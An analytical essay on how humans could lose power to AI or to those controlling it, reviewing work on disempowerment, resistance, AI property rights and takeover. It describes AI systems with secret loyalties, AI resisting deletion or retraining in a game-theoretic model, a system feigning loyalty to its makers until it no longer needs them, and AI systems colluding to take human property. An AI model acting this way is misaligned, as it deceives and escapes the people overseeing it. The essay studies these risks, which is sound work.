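Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised and how complex laws become. Increases in these measures would be useful warnings that most people were losing influence. But they could occur in all three outcomes, so we couldn't tell from them who was gaining it.

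Obedience could also be a misleading test of who holds power. Robots with a secret loyalty would obey the army's orders until their real master wanted something else. A dictator might appear to be in charge while approving whatever his systems proposed, and nobody would know whether they would obey him until he rejected a proposal. To find out, people would have to give the systems orders that conflicted with what they were already doing, while it was still safe for the systems to disobey.

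### What would be left to reverse the loss

Enslaved Americans gained their freedom when white Americans fought one another and the Union needed soldiers. Wives gained property rights from men who had daughters and an interest in other families' children. Other groups regained power because employers needed their work or rulers feared revolt. Many of these conditions would be missing in a world with very capable AI.

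| What past recoveries relied on | A small group commands AI | A few states dominate | AI answers to no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful human allies | dissenters within the group | rival states, or voters in the dominant ones | none |
| Needed work or goods | very little, once robots do most work | minerals and specialised industries | only what the systems can't yet make or repair |
| War | only if the group splits | between dominant states | between AI systems, with people as bystanders or perhaps allies |
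| Revolt | weak against loyal machines | weak, unless a rival state supplies help | weak, and with nobody to surrender |

Rule by a small group may be easier to escape than it looks, because the rulers will eventually die. When the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco died in November 1975, his chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, helped to dismantle the dictatorship, and Spain held free elections in June 1977. Franco could not enforce his wishes after his death, but a ruler with loyal AI might be able to, by ordering the systems to obey only successors who kept to his rules. Whether a dictatorship remained reversible could depend on whether such orders were possible.

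If no one controlled AI systems, people would have leverage only until the systems could maintain themselves. The systems would have a reason to bargain while they needed people to mine copper, build chip factories and repair power lines. With human-level AI this period might last for decades, but superhuman AI could shorten it greatly by designing robots to do the work.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the cruellest past systems depended on people, so they tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. Automation would remove that limit. Carvalho adds that people may stop learning skills if they can't hope to compete with AI and see few others succeed by learning. A country that later regained control might then have too few doctors and engineers to do without the machines.

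### Would people resist in time?

Resistance would have the best chance while people were still needed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating the public as onlookers. They argue that each loss of influence leads to another, but he thinks they neglect the opposite feedback, in which people notice a loss and act to stop it.

He calls the extreme case a "social singularity", adapting the term "technological singularity", a threshold after which AI would transform the world. A social singularity is a break in the life of a society caused by people expecting that threshold, and it may come before the threshold itself. The expectation could also prevent the threshold from being reached, if fear of advanced AI led to laws or unrest that halted its development.

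Jedlička supports his objection with past revolts against machines. From 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites broke the machines that threatened their livelihoods, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He also points to American screenwriters, who demanded limits on AI in their 2023 strike and, after 148 days, won rules that prevented studios from treating AI as a writer. But the Luddites failed after Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and the government sent some 12,000 soldiers against them.

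These examples make a smooth decline seem less likely, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. The screenwriters won because studios still needed their scripts. Jedlička accepts that the outcome of a revolt is unpredictable, and that a failed one can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also expects some people, whom he calls "AI-loyalists", to defend AI, including industry workers and people attached to AI companions. The main conflict might then be between groups of people, with the systems' owners able to count on human support.

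Jedlička's doubts about whether the loss would be worldwide are more persuasive. The European Union might cushion workers with welfare and regulation, while China's ruling party could limit anything that threatened its own position. With such differences, people in one country could learn from another or appeal to it, provided the slower countries could withstand competition from the faster ones.

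In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) observe that most people have done very little to resist. They blame a division between people who are already losing work, such as illustrators, and people who may lose it later. They note that in 2022 many digital artists thought the danger was exaggerated and decided to wait, but image generators improved enormously within a year.

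Their model describes a series of battles between a movement to restrict AI and those who want it to replace workers. Each side has a fixed total strength divided into equal parts, and one part from each side fights at a time. Each victory pushes the front one step forward, until one side has lost all its ground. The movement's chance of winning is:

(1 − k^m) / (1 − k^(m + n)), where k = s × m / n

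Here m is the number of parts in the movement, n is the number among its opponents, and s is the opponents' total strength relative to the movement's. If k is 1, the chance is m / (m + n). Suppose the opponents are four times as strong but divided into ten parts.

| Parts in the movement | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | under 1% |

The united movement does well here only because it meets its opponents one at a time. If they united too, its chance would fall to 20%.

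Uniting has a cost, and every member has to agree to it. A member agrees if:

(increase in the chance of winning) × b / (e^r − 1) > c

Here b is what victory would be worth to her each year, c is what she would give up by uniting, and r is how steeply she discounts the future. Suppose that uniting two halves would raise the chance of victory from 39% to 60% and that b is 1. She will give up as much as about 4.2 if she values each year about 5% less than the one before, but only about 0.3 if she values each year 39% less.

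Short-sightedness is one of five attitudes that keep people from uniting in this model. People may also underestimate the harm they face, or believe they will gain from being on the other side. They may think that defeat or victory is certain, so unity seems to make no difference. Park and Tegmark cite remarks by AI executives that could encourage these attitudes, but acknowledge that the remarks don't prove any intention to divide people. Their historical examples, from the Napoleonic Wars to packaging companies' campaigns against litter, illustrate the model but don't test it.

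In Weingast's two-group model, the spared group stands aside because it really is safe. Park and Tegmark's future victims mostly stand aside because they misjudge the danger, so better information could change their minds. It would not persuade someone with a large stake in an AI company, who might correctly expect to gain for as long as her ownership rights were honored. So resistance could be fierce, as Jedlička expects, and still fail because too many people had good reason not to join.

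### The calls to slow down in 2026

Some of the people with the most to gain from AI have asked for it to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. The head of OpenAI agreed, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Later that month OpenAI paused training its latest models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

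The pause is good evidence that people still control AI systems, since a company's managers could decide to stop. It is weaker evidence that anyone outside the company has such control. Ordinary people had no vote on the pause and will have none on when it ends. They do have indirect leverage, because companies fear lawsuits, regulation and losing staff, and governments fear voters. President Trump nevertheless promised not to hold the industry back, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).

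Even executives have trouble stopping AI development on their own. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Amodei's appeal for coordination seven months later fits the arms-race interpretation, in which each company could stop its systems but fears what its rivals would do. An agreement could solve that problem if there were a way to check that everyone kept to it.

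### Safeguards that would preserve leverage

Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. A proposal may make people richer or better informed and still leave them with nothing they could withhold from those in power, so one test of each proposal is what people could do if those in power broke their promises.

**Broad ownership of AI** would give people an income, but not necessarily any leverage. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, the payment fell from $2,072 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could still vote against him. Shares in AI companies would be more secure if they carried votes that managers had to obey, or if the computers could run only with the shareholders' continuing consent.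 Broad ownership would then make it harder for a small group to take command. It would do little for citizens of countries without AI companies unless they received shares too, and it would not help anyone if the AI systems ignored their owners.

**An AI delegate for each citizen** could read laws, negotiate and argue on her behalf as fast as the systems on the other side. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their proposals. In Park and Tegmark's terms, delegates might greatly reduce the cost of uniting, because millions of them could agree on a boycott in an afternoon. They might also warn people who were likely to be the next to lose power. But a delegate can only bargain with what its client has, so it has no leverage if nobody needs her work, money or consent. Whoever could alter the delegates would also gain power over everyone who relied on them, so people would need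 a choice of suppliers and some way to detect secret loyalties.

**Limits on automating coercion** would preserve people's leverage most directly. If the law required human police officers to make arrests and human soldiers to control weapons, a ruler would still need people who could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose related measures, including AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, audits of those systems for hidden loyalties, and several independent suppliers of AI for critical government work, so that no single company could disable or command all of it.

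Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a restriction makes people give up, the more they gain by evading it, and that a country that restrains itself may lose out to one that doesn't. They therefore expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps. The problem is most serious for armies, because a state that kept slow human crews might lose a war. A country would give up much less by keeping human police, since this would not weaken it against foreign enemies. Yet a government with an automated army could turn it on its own people, so a rule requiring human police would also have to keep the army out of domestic politics, and human officers would need the means to enforce it.

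These safeguards would all be hard to introduce late. A parliament can require human police while it still controls the budget and the government still needs taxpayers, but a ruler who already has obedient machines would have no reason to sign such a law.

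## Whether AI systems would keep laws that protect powerless humans

Rulers who no longer needed people might still govern by law, and so might AI systems that answered to no one. People could then lose all their leverage and still keep their homes and savings, as most pensioners living abroad do. Hanson argued for such a future in 2009, after most of the students he asked said they wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. A group of experts he met around the same time would accept powerful robots but thought it very important to give them the right values.

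Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. Someone who has to move abroad looks for a country where goods are cheap and theft is rare, not one whose people are short and sickly or give the right answers to a survey of values. Similarly, in the retirement he imagined, the robots' respect for people's property would matter most. He hoped robots would use the same law among themselves as they used with people. If they needed that law to settle their own disputes, they would have their own reasons to preserve it.

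He conceded that people would be worse off if robots wanted the same scarce things, such as space on a hiking trail, but he expected this to matter much less than peace and productivity. He may have underestimated this competition, because AI systems may also want a great deal of land and energy, which people need to survive.

Most of the earlier explanations for pensioners' safety depend on some humans having power. Only the precedent argument could still work if machines held all the power.

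### The precedent argument applied to machines

When Guive applies the precedent argument to AI, he relies on five claims:

1. There will be many AI systems with separate interests.
2. They will need secure property in order to deal with one another.
3. They will not be able to coordinate perfectly.
4. If they took humans' property, each would have reason to think it might be next.
5. They will gain power gradually, inside human law, and will find that law costly to replace.

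If all five are true, AI systems would leave people's property alone even if people did no useful work and could not defend themselves. The systems would not need to care about people as long as they took into account the risk to their own property.

Guive compares this with Alaska, whose wealth outside federal property he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. He thinks they hold back mainly because seizing Alaskans' wealth would destroy trust in property everywhere. But Alaskans can also vote, they have relatives in other states, and people from other states can become Alaskans by moving there. These other protections make it hard to tell how much the fear of setting a precedent restrains the other states.

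His evidence that economies need secure property is stronger. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon reversed some of these policies. But the Bolsheviks took from factory owners, peasants and traders, so few people could feel safe. When the US state of Georgia took land only from the Cherokee, settlers kept buying land. AI systems might therefore need secure property among themselves without needing to respect anyone else's.

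### Many systems or one

A single AI system that controlled everything would have nobody to reassure. Guive accepts this, so his argument depends partly on how quickly AI could improve itself. The researchers Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth describe this speed with r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does the research, progress slows down when r is below 1, but when r is above 1 each improvement brings the next one sooner, and one system might get far ahead of all the others.

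Estimates of r are usually below 1 for crop yields and between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors. Guive thinks there is about an even chance that r has exceeded 1 in recent AI research. But past progress also relied on more chips and new data, which could not grow as fast as software, so in January 2026 he put the chance of a software explosion at only 5% to 10%.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies to arguments like Guive's. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. They think it is hard to predict how many AI systems there will be, and that several systems might build a single successor to pursue their combined goals, or merge to avoid the losses of competing.

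The number of machines could also be misleading. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in a law review article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, that millions of copies of a model might share one goal and act as a single decision-maker. If three companies' models ran the economy, an agreement to divide up humans' property might need only three parties, however many copies were at work, and three parties could agree much more easily than three million.

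### Could AI systems leave humans out?

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems could respect one another's property and still take ours. If you saw a farmer take eggs from his hen, you would not conclude that he might rob you too. People have never extended their property law to animals, and they settled the dodo's island without treating it as the dodo's property. Two AI systems could likewise agree on what belonged to each of them without treating anything as belonging to humans.

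Guive replies that people don't trade with animals mainly because they can't communicate with them. He takes this point from the researcher Katja Grace, who argued that ants could do valuable jobs, such as cleaning pipes, if we could explain what we wanted. AI systems can already talk to people. But communication helps only those who have something to offer or a way to enforce a promise. The Cherokee, for example, lost their land even though they could negotiate and even win in court.

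The comparison with hens has a different weakness. Unlike hens and farmers, people and AI systems might own shares in the same companies, recorded in the same register. Cancelling only the humans' shares would mean altering a record that AI owners also relied on. A basic income reserved for humans would be easier to cancel, because no AI system would have a claim of the same kind. Like the samurai's stipends, it could disappear without making other owners doubt that their property was safe.

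Guive also argues that large differences in sophistication seldom lead to expropriation. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't seize his stock. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their land, and even the Mongols and the conquistadors didn't take everything from the peoples they conquered. But these rulers needed their subjects' work and taxes, and the ice cream seller can call the police, who don't need Amazon's permission to help him. So the examples don't show how people would fare without any leverage.

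### Reading another system's intentions

Precedents matter because people use others' past behavior to predict what they will do. If a business partner cheats a stranger, you may decide not to trust him with your money. But if you could read his mind and see that he would cheat strangers and never you, you would learn nothing useful from how he treated the stranger.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to be able to make agreements with one another that leave humans out. The systems might inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could check their intentions. Two of them could also oversee the construction of a third that both trusted. Humans could not safely join such an arrangement, because they could not tell an honest design from one built to cheat them.

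Guive doubts that checking would work so well. Even rational parties may fail to reach agreements, because they hide their strengths or can't bind themselves to keep a promise. He notes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a flaw in an enforcer that they build together. He concludes that AI systems will probably coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly.

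AI systems may not need perfect coordination to exclude humans from the law's protection. Slaveholders and settlers could not read one another's minds, but they could all see whom the law excluded. AI systems would need only to trust that a rule against robbing other AI systems would hold. Human-level systems might well lack that trust, and would then have to judge one another largely by their conduct. Superhuman systems are more likely to have better ways to judge one another.

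### How likely each system is to be next

Much of this dispute comes down to one probability. In the earlier example of a ruler and two groups, the spared group should defend the victims if standing aside raised its own chance of being next by more than one third. An AI system would face a similar choice, except that it might also receive part of what the others took. It should defend humans if:

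(added chance of being next) × (loss if next) > (cost of defending humans) + (its share of the proceeds)

| Loss if next | Cost of defending humans | Share of the proceeds | Added chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | more than 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | more than 2 in 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 49 | more than 1 in 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | more than 1 in 50 |

The last two rows compare an AI system's choice when humans own a great deal with its choice when they own very little. A system with 100 to lose would run a large risk to gain another 49, but hardly any risk to gain 1. On this reasoning, people's property would be safest once it was too small a part of the economy to be worth taking. They could still live well on a small part of an enormous economy.

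The dangerous time would be earlier, when people still owned nearly everything and AI systems had become strong enough to take it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey the mice. They don't claim to know when or how the arrangement would end, but they expect the city's humans to end up with almost all the power.

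As in the two-group example, a long future makes caution more worthwhile. AI systems could last for a very long time, so even a slight doubt about whether the line between humans and AI systems would hold might restrain them. But if that line were completely reliable, the added risk would be zero, and a longer future would not make caution more worthwhile.

If AI systems took property from humans, the risk to their own property would depend on how they chose whom to take it from. They would be safe if they took it only from biological beings. But if they took it from anyone too weak to defend it, older AI systems might be next, and every system could expect to become old compared with its successors. Each would then have a reason to defend humans' property, just as young workers have a reason to defend pensions, because it could expect to need the same protection later.

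The line between people the law protects and people it doesn't can also move. Guive cites Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for a poem that begins with the persecution of other groups and ends with his own. Niemöller at first supported Hitler, and objected only when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. Guive concludes that people protect themselves by defending others' rights. The story supports him, but Jews outside the church had already lost many of their rights by the time Niemöller objected, which shows how long someone may take to notice that the line has moved.

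### Growing up inside human law

Guive expects AI systems to inherit human law because they will not become better than people at everything at once. For a while they will need human partners and will hold contracts and property under human rules. By the time human work is obsolete, they will rely on those rules in their dealings with each other. If ownership were thoroughly mixed by then, with AI systems and people holding shares in the same companies, taking property only from people would be disruptive.

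This requires AI systems to have property, and at present the law treats them as property. Guive thinks that keeping them in that position would make "AI systems against humans" the obvious way to divide into sides. Slave revolts have sometimes led to indiscriminate killing. In Haiti in 1804, the ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines, a former slave, ordered the killing of the French who remained. Guive thinks savings could deter an AI system from revolt even if it only wanted to buy paper clips.

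He also expects property rights to improve AI systems' goals. If AI systems could keep their wages, the company that built them would recover its training costs only if they wanted to repay it. The company would therefore have a commercial reason to work out how to make AI want what its makers want. But a system might pretend to want to repay the company until it no longer needed it.

An inherited legal system can survive while one group loses its rights. Within a few years, the Meiji government both strengthened farmers' titles to land and ended the samurai's stipends. AI systems could likewise keep human contract law but add a short rule limiting who can own property. The difficulty of replacing a whole legal system therefore gives humans only weak protection against a small amendment to it.

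### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Salib and Goldstein also want AI systems to own property and make enforceable contracts, but they base their argument on the gains from trade. They begin with today's law, under which a company can delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. A capable system would have reason to resist, and people would have reason to strike first. Each side chooses either to attack the other, which means disabling it permanently, or to ignore it.

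| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end with 1,000, although both would have had 3,000 if they had left each other alone. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth less than peace, neither side would have to fight.

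A promise never to delete AI systems might not solve the problem, because people would gain by withdrawing it later and the systems would therefore have reason to doubt it. The two sides might also be unable to agree on terms. Under the promise, people would go on making the systems work for them but treat them a little better. The systems would accept this if they got more than 1,000, and people would prefer it to leaving the systems alone if they kept more than 3,000. With 5,000 to divide, the systems could receive 1,500 and people 3,500. If conflict were a little more damaging and there were only 3,999 to divide, no split would satisfy both.

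A treaty not to attack would be no better, because the winner of a war could abolish the courts meant to enforce the treaty. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power. Without a court, a party that took the goods and gave nothing back would gain 5 and leave the other with 0, so nobody would trade. With a court, cheating brings no advantage, and each honest trade gives both sides 3.

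Three is much less than 5,000, but the two sides can trade many times. After 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than either could gain from a successful surprise attack. An attack would end the trading, so both sides now have a reason to keep the peace.

### How patient both sides would have to be

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. They suggest that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed. With a constant discount, however, even an endless series of trades has a limited value:

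value of all future trades = 3 / (discount per trade)

If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the whole series is worth 3,000, so attacking for 5,000 is better. Peace is worth more only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. With daily trades, the two sides could value next year's gains at as little as about 80% of this year's and still prefer peace. With monthly trades, they would have to discount by less than 1% a year. The numbers are only illustrative, but impatience could make attacking the better choice however long trade lasted.

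Both sides must also trust each other, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack first. If the decision is treated as a single choice and future trade is worth 5,001, each side would have to be about 99.9% sure of the other's peaceful intentions. If trade is worth 6,000, each would have to be only 50% sure. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help build this trust, because granting them to AI systems would signal that people intend to trade.

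They cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in such studies could all still hurt one another or had something the others wanted.

Trade may do less to prevent conflict when each side has many partners. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) cites research by Martin and colleagues in which trade between two countries made war between them less likely, while trade with many others could make it more likely by giving each country alternatives. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player, so their model leaves out this problem. If there were many AI systems, each could replace its human customers with other AI systems.

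The precedent argument is hard to combine with the argument from trade. It depends on there being many AI systems, so that each has others to fear, but trade protects people best when the systems have few trading partners besides humans.

### If human work became worthless

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing to offer. AI systems might still buy land or minerals from people, but only until they had enough. After that, people would have to sell their labor.

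Comparative advantage might keep human work valuable, depending on what the AI systems were short of. In one example, an AI system's only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live and their work frees the system's chips for mathematics. If it is short of energy, it will do better to maintain the servers itself and keep the energy that people would have used. A more capable system might still employ people, because it could invent a new source of energy and run short of chips instead.

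The problem could begin well before human work lost its value. If both sides knew that the ten-thousandth trade would be the last worth making, neither would have any future trade to protect after it, so both would attack. Expecting that, each would attack before the ten-thousandth trade instead, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trade, back to the first. Salib and Goldstein note that peace in their model requires trade to have no fixed end. If the end were uncertain, the chance of it coming at any given trade would have to stay very small, because a 0.1% chance per trade reduces the value of peace as much as a 0.1% discount.

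People might also deter an attack by ensuring that AI systems would lose a lot in a war. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that. If AI systems instead had a 95% chance of winning and war would destroy only 2% of resources, they could expect about 93% from fighting and people about 5%. Both would still gain from a bargain, but people could insist on only a little more than 5%. If the systems were certain to win without losing anything, people could not insist on anything.

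Being useful to AI systems can also endanger people. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are strong enough to control people but still have something to gain or fear from them. In that zone, systems might force people to work instead of paying them, as planters did with slaves. Whether force worked better than trade for the systems would depend on how well people could resist or get help from other AI systems. Stronger systems might have no reason to control people, but might still take the resources people need to live.

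Salib and Goldstein's model therefore protects people who still have leverage because they can work, fight or destroy something valuable. It offers a way to delay general disempowerment, or perhaps to avoid it. Once human work was worthless and resistance hopeless, people would again have to rely on precedent, as Guive recognises when he criticises Salib and Goldstein's assumption that AI systems will want human labour.

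Property rights might even bring that day closer by giving AI systems money to buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withhold some of the rights that people have. AI systems would have no right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their abilities secret. These limits could help only while somebody was able to enforce them.

### Would a peaceful loss of power be acceptable?

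Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that people should distinguish a violent AI takeover from a peaceful one. In a peaceful takeover, AI systems would come to do most of the work and own most of the wealth through trade and lawful agreements. Humans' share of power would shrink, but they might be much richer than they are now. Barnett thinks this outcome could be acceptable, and he doesn't regard the loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself.

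If the economy became a thousand times larger while humans' share of its wealth fell from 100% to 1%, people would together own ten times as much as before. This would be relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment, provided that the prices of land and energy did not rise faster than people's wealth.

Bales separates three kinds of disempowerment, which makes it possible to judge such an outcome more precisely. The table applies them to a future in which people live like Hanson's retirees.

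| Kind | What it means | Would Hanson's retirees suffer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over people | probably, even if the systems rarely used it |
| Incapacitation | people can't build good lives for themselves | not while the law and their income lasted |
| Disenfranchisement | humanity can't influence the course of civilisation | yes |

In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People could run their own affairs and live well, but would have a say in almost nothing else. Some readers may hesitate to call that disempowerment. Bales thinks whether the word applies depends partly on how bad the outcome is, a question he leaves mostly open.

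He does suggest what the judgement should take into account. If a cruel dictator lost control to AI systems, the loss would matter less than if a democracy did. It would also matter whether the systems used their power to build something good. If they had interests that counted morally and greatly outnumbered people, it might even be just for them to have most of the say. But that would not mean people should want to create them, just as parents may owe a child a share of the house once the child is born without having had any duty to have the child.

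Barnett's case is therefore strongest if nobody is incapacitated and the AI systems live worthwhile lives. Even then, someone who values human self-government for its own sake could still object to the loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues take this view, calling relative disempowerment bad in itself.

### Freedom that depends on someone else

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives another reason to object. He belongs to the republican tradition, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices and the other has no effective control over how it uses this power, even if it never interferes. In one of Pettit's examples, a rider lets a horse go wherever it likes. The horse still isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment.

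In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's theory to argue that even kind superhuman AI would be disastrous for human freedom. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. People would have to guess what the machines wanted and avoid displeasing them, as employees do with an unpredictable boss.

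Law does not remove domination if the people it protects can't control those who enforce it. On Pettit's account, a democratic government can tax and police its citizens without dominating them, because they can challenge its decisions. Sparrow adds that citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it. If AI systems spared humans' property only because they feared one another, they would not be acting on a whim, but people would have no more control over them than over a kind master. A right to sue would give people some control only if the systems obeyed rulings against them.

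By this standard, many people are already partly unfree. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that today's AI subjects its users to domination. People can at least elect politicians who will regulate the companies behind it, and can sometimes sue those companies. They could do neither if AI systems answered to no one.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's reasoning would also apply to a perfectly good God, who would have power over us that we could neither control nor overthrow. If domination is always a reason to wish that the dominating party did not exist, we should wish that God did not exist, even if God never harmed us. Many people would reject that conclusion, so they have reason to reject one of Sparrow's assumptions. Luck also points out that Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain an ideal republic.

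Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* reports Luck's view that losing some freedom need not be bad if people lose it to "the right kind of agent", one that tries to give them as much freedom as possible. But God is perfectly good by definition, whereas people would have to trust engineers' claims that an AI system is good, and could not undo a mistake. Hanson's law-abiding robots would not qualify, because they need not care about human freedom. Luck's argument is therefore somewhat reassuring about an AI system known to be benevolent, but offers little reassurance about one that merely obeys the law.

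How much this loss matters depends partly on one's values. Patients accept a surgeon's complete control over them during an operation because it makes them better off and soon ends. Permanent dependence is harder to accept, especially if those in control might change their minds.

### How long protection could last without leverage

Even a small annual risk adds up. If there were a 1% chance each year that AI systems would stop protecting humans, the chance that they had stopped would reach 50% after about 69 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 690 years. Humans without leverage could only hope that the risk was very small, because they could not respond to warning signs by striking, voting or changing sides.

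People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. Suppose a government of AI systems taxes all land at 2% of its value each year. An AI company that earns 20% a year from its land can easily pay. A family that only lives on its land may have no income to cover the tax, so it sells 2% of its remaining land each year, and after about 34 years it has half left. The tax treats both owners alike, so it gives AI systems no reason to think they will lose their own property next. After allotment, many Native American owners lost their plots to ordinary property taxes that settlers also paid.

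Salib and Goldstein observe that foreigners often keep their property even without political rights. Governments seldom tax immigrants and foreign companies so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. The same incentive might protect an AI system that has no vote but does valuable work, but humans could rely on it much less if AI systems made the law and had no use for human work.

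People could try to write a permanent tax exemption into law while they still had the power. A large enough exemption might keep a family on its land indefinitely. But AI systems that owned property would not share the exemption, so they could repeal it without making their own property less secure.
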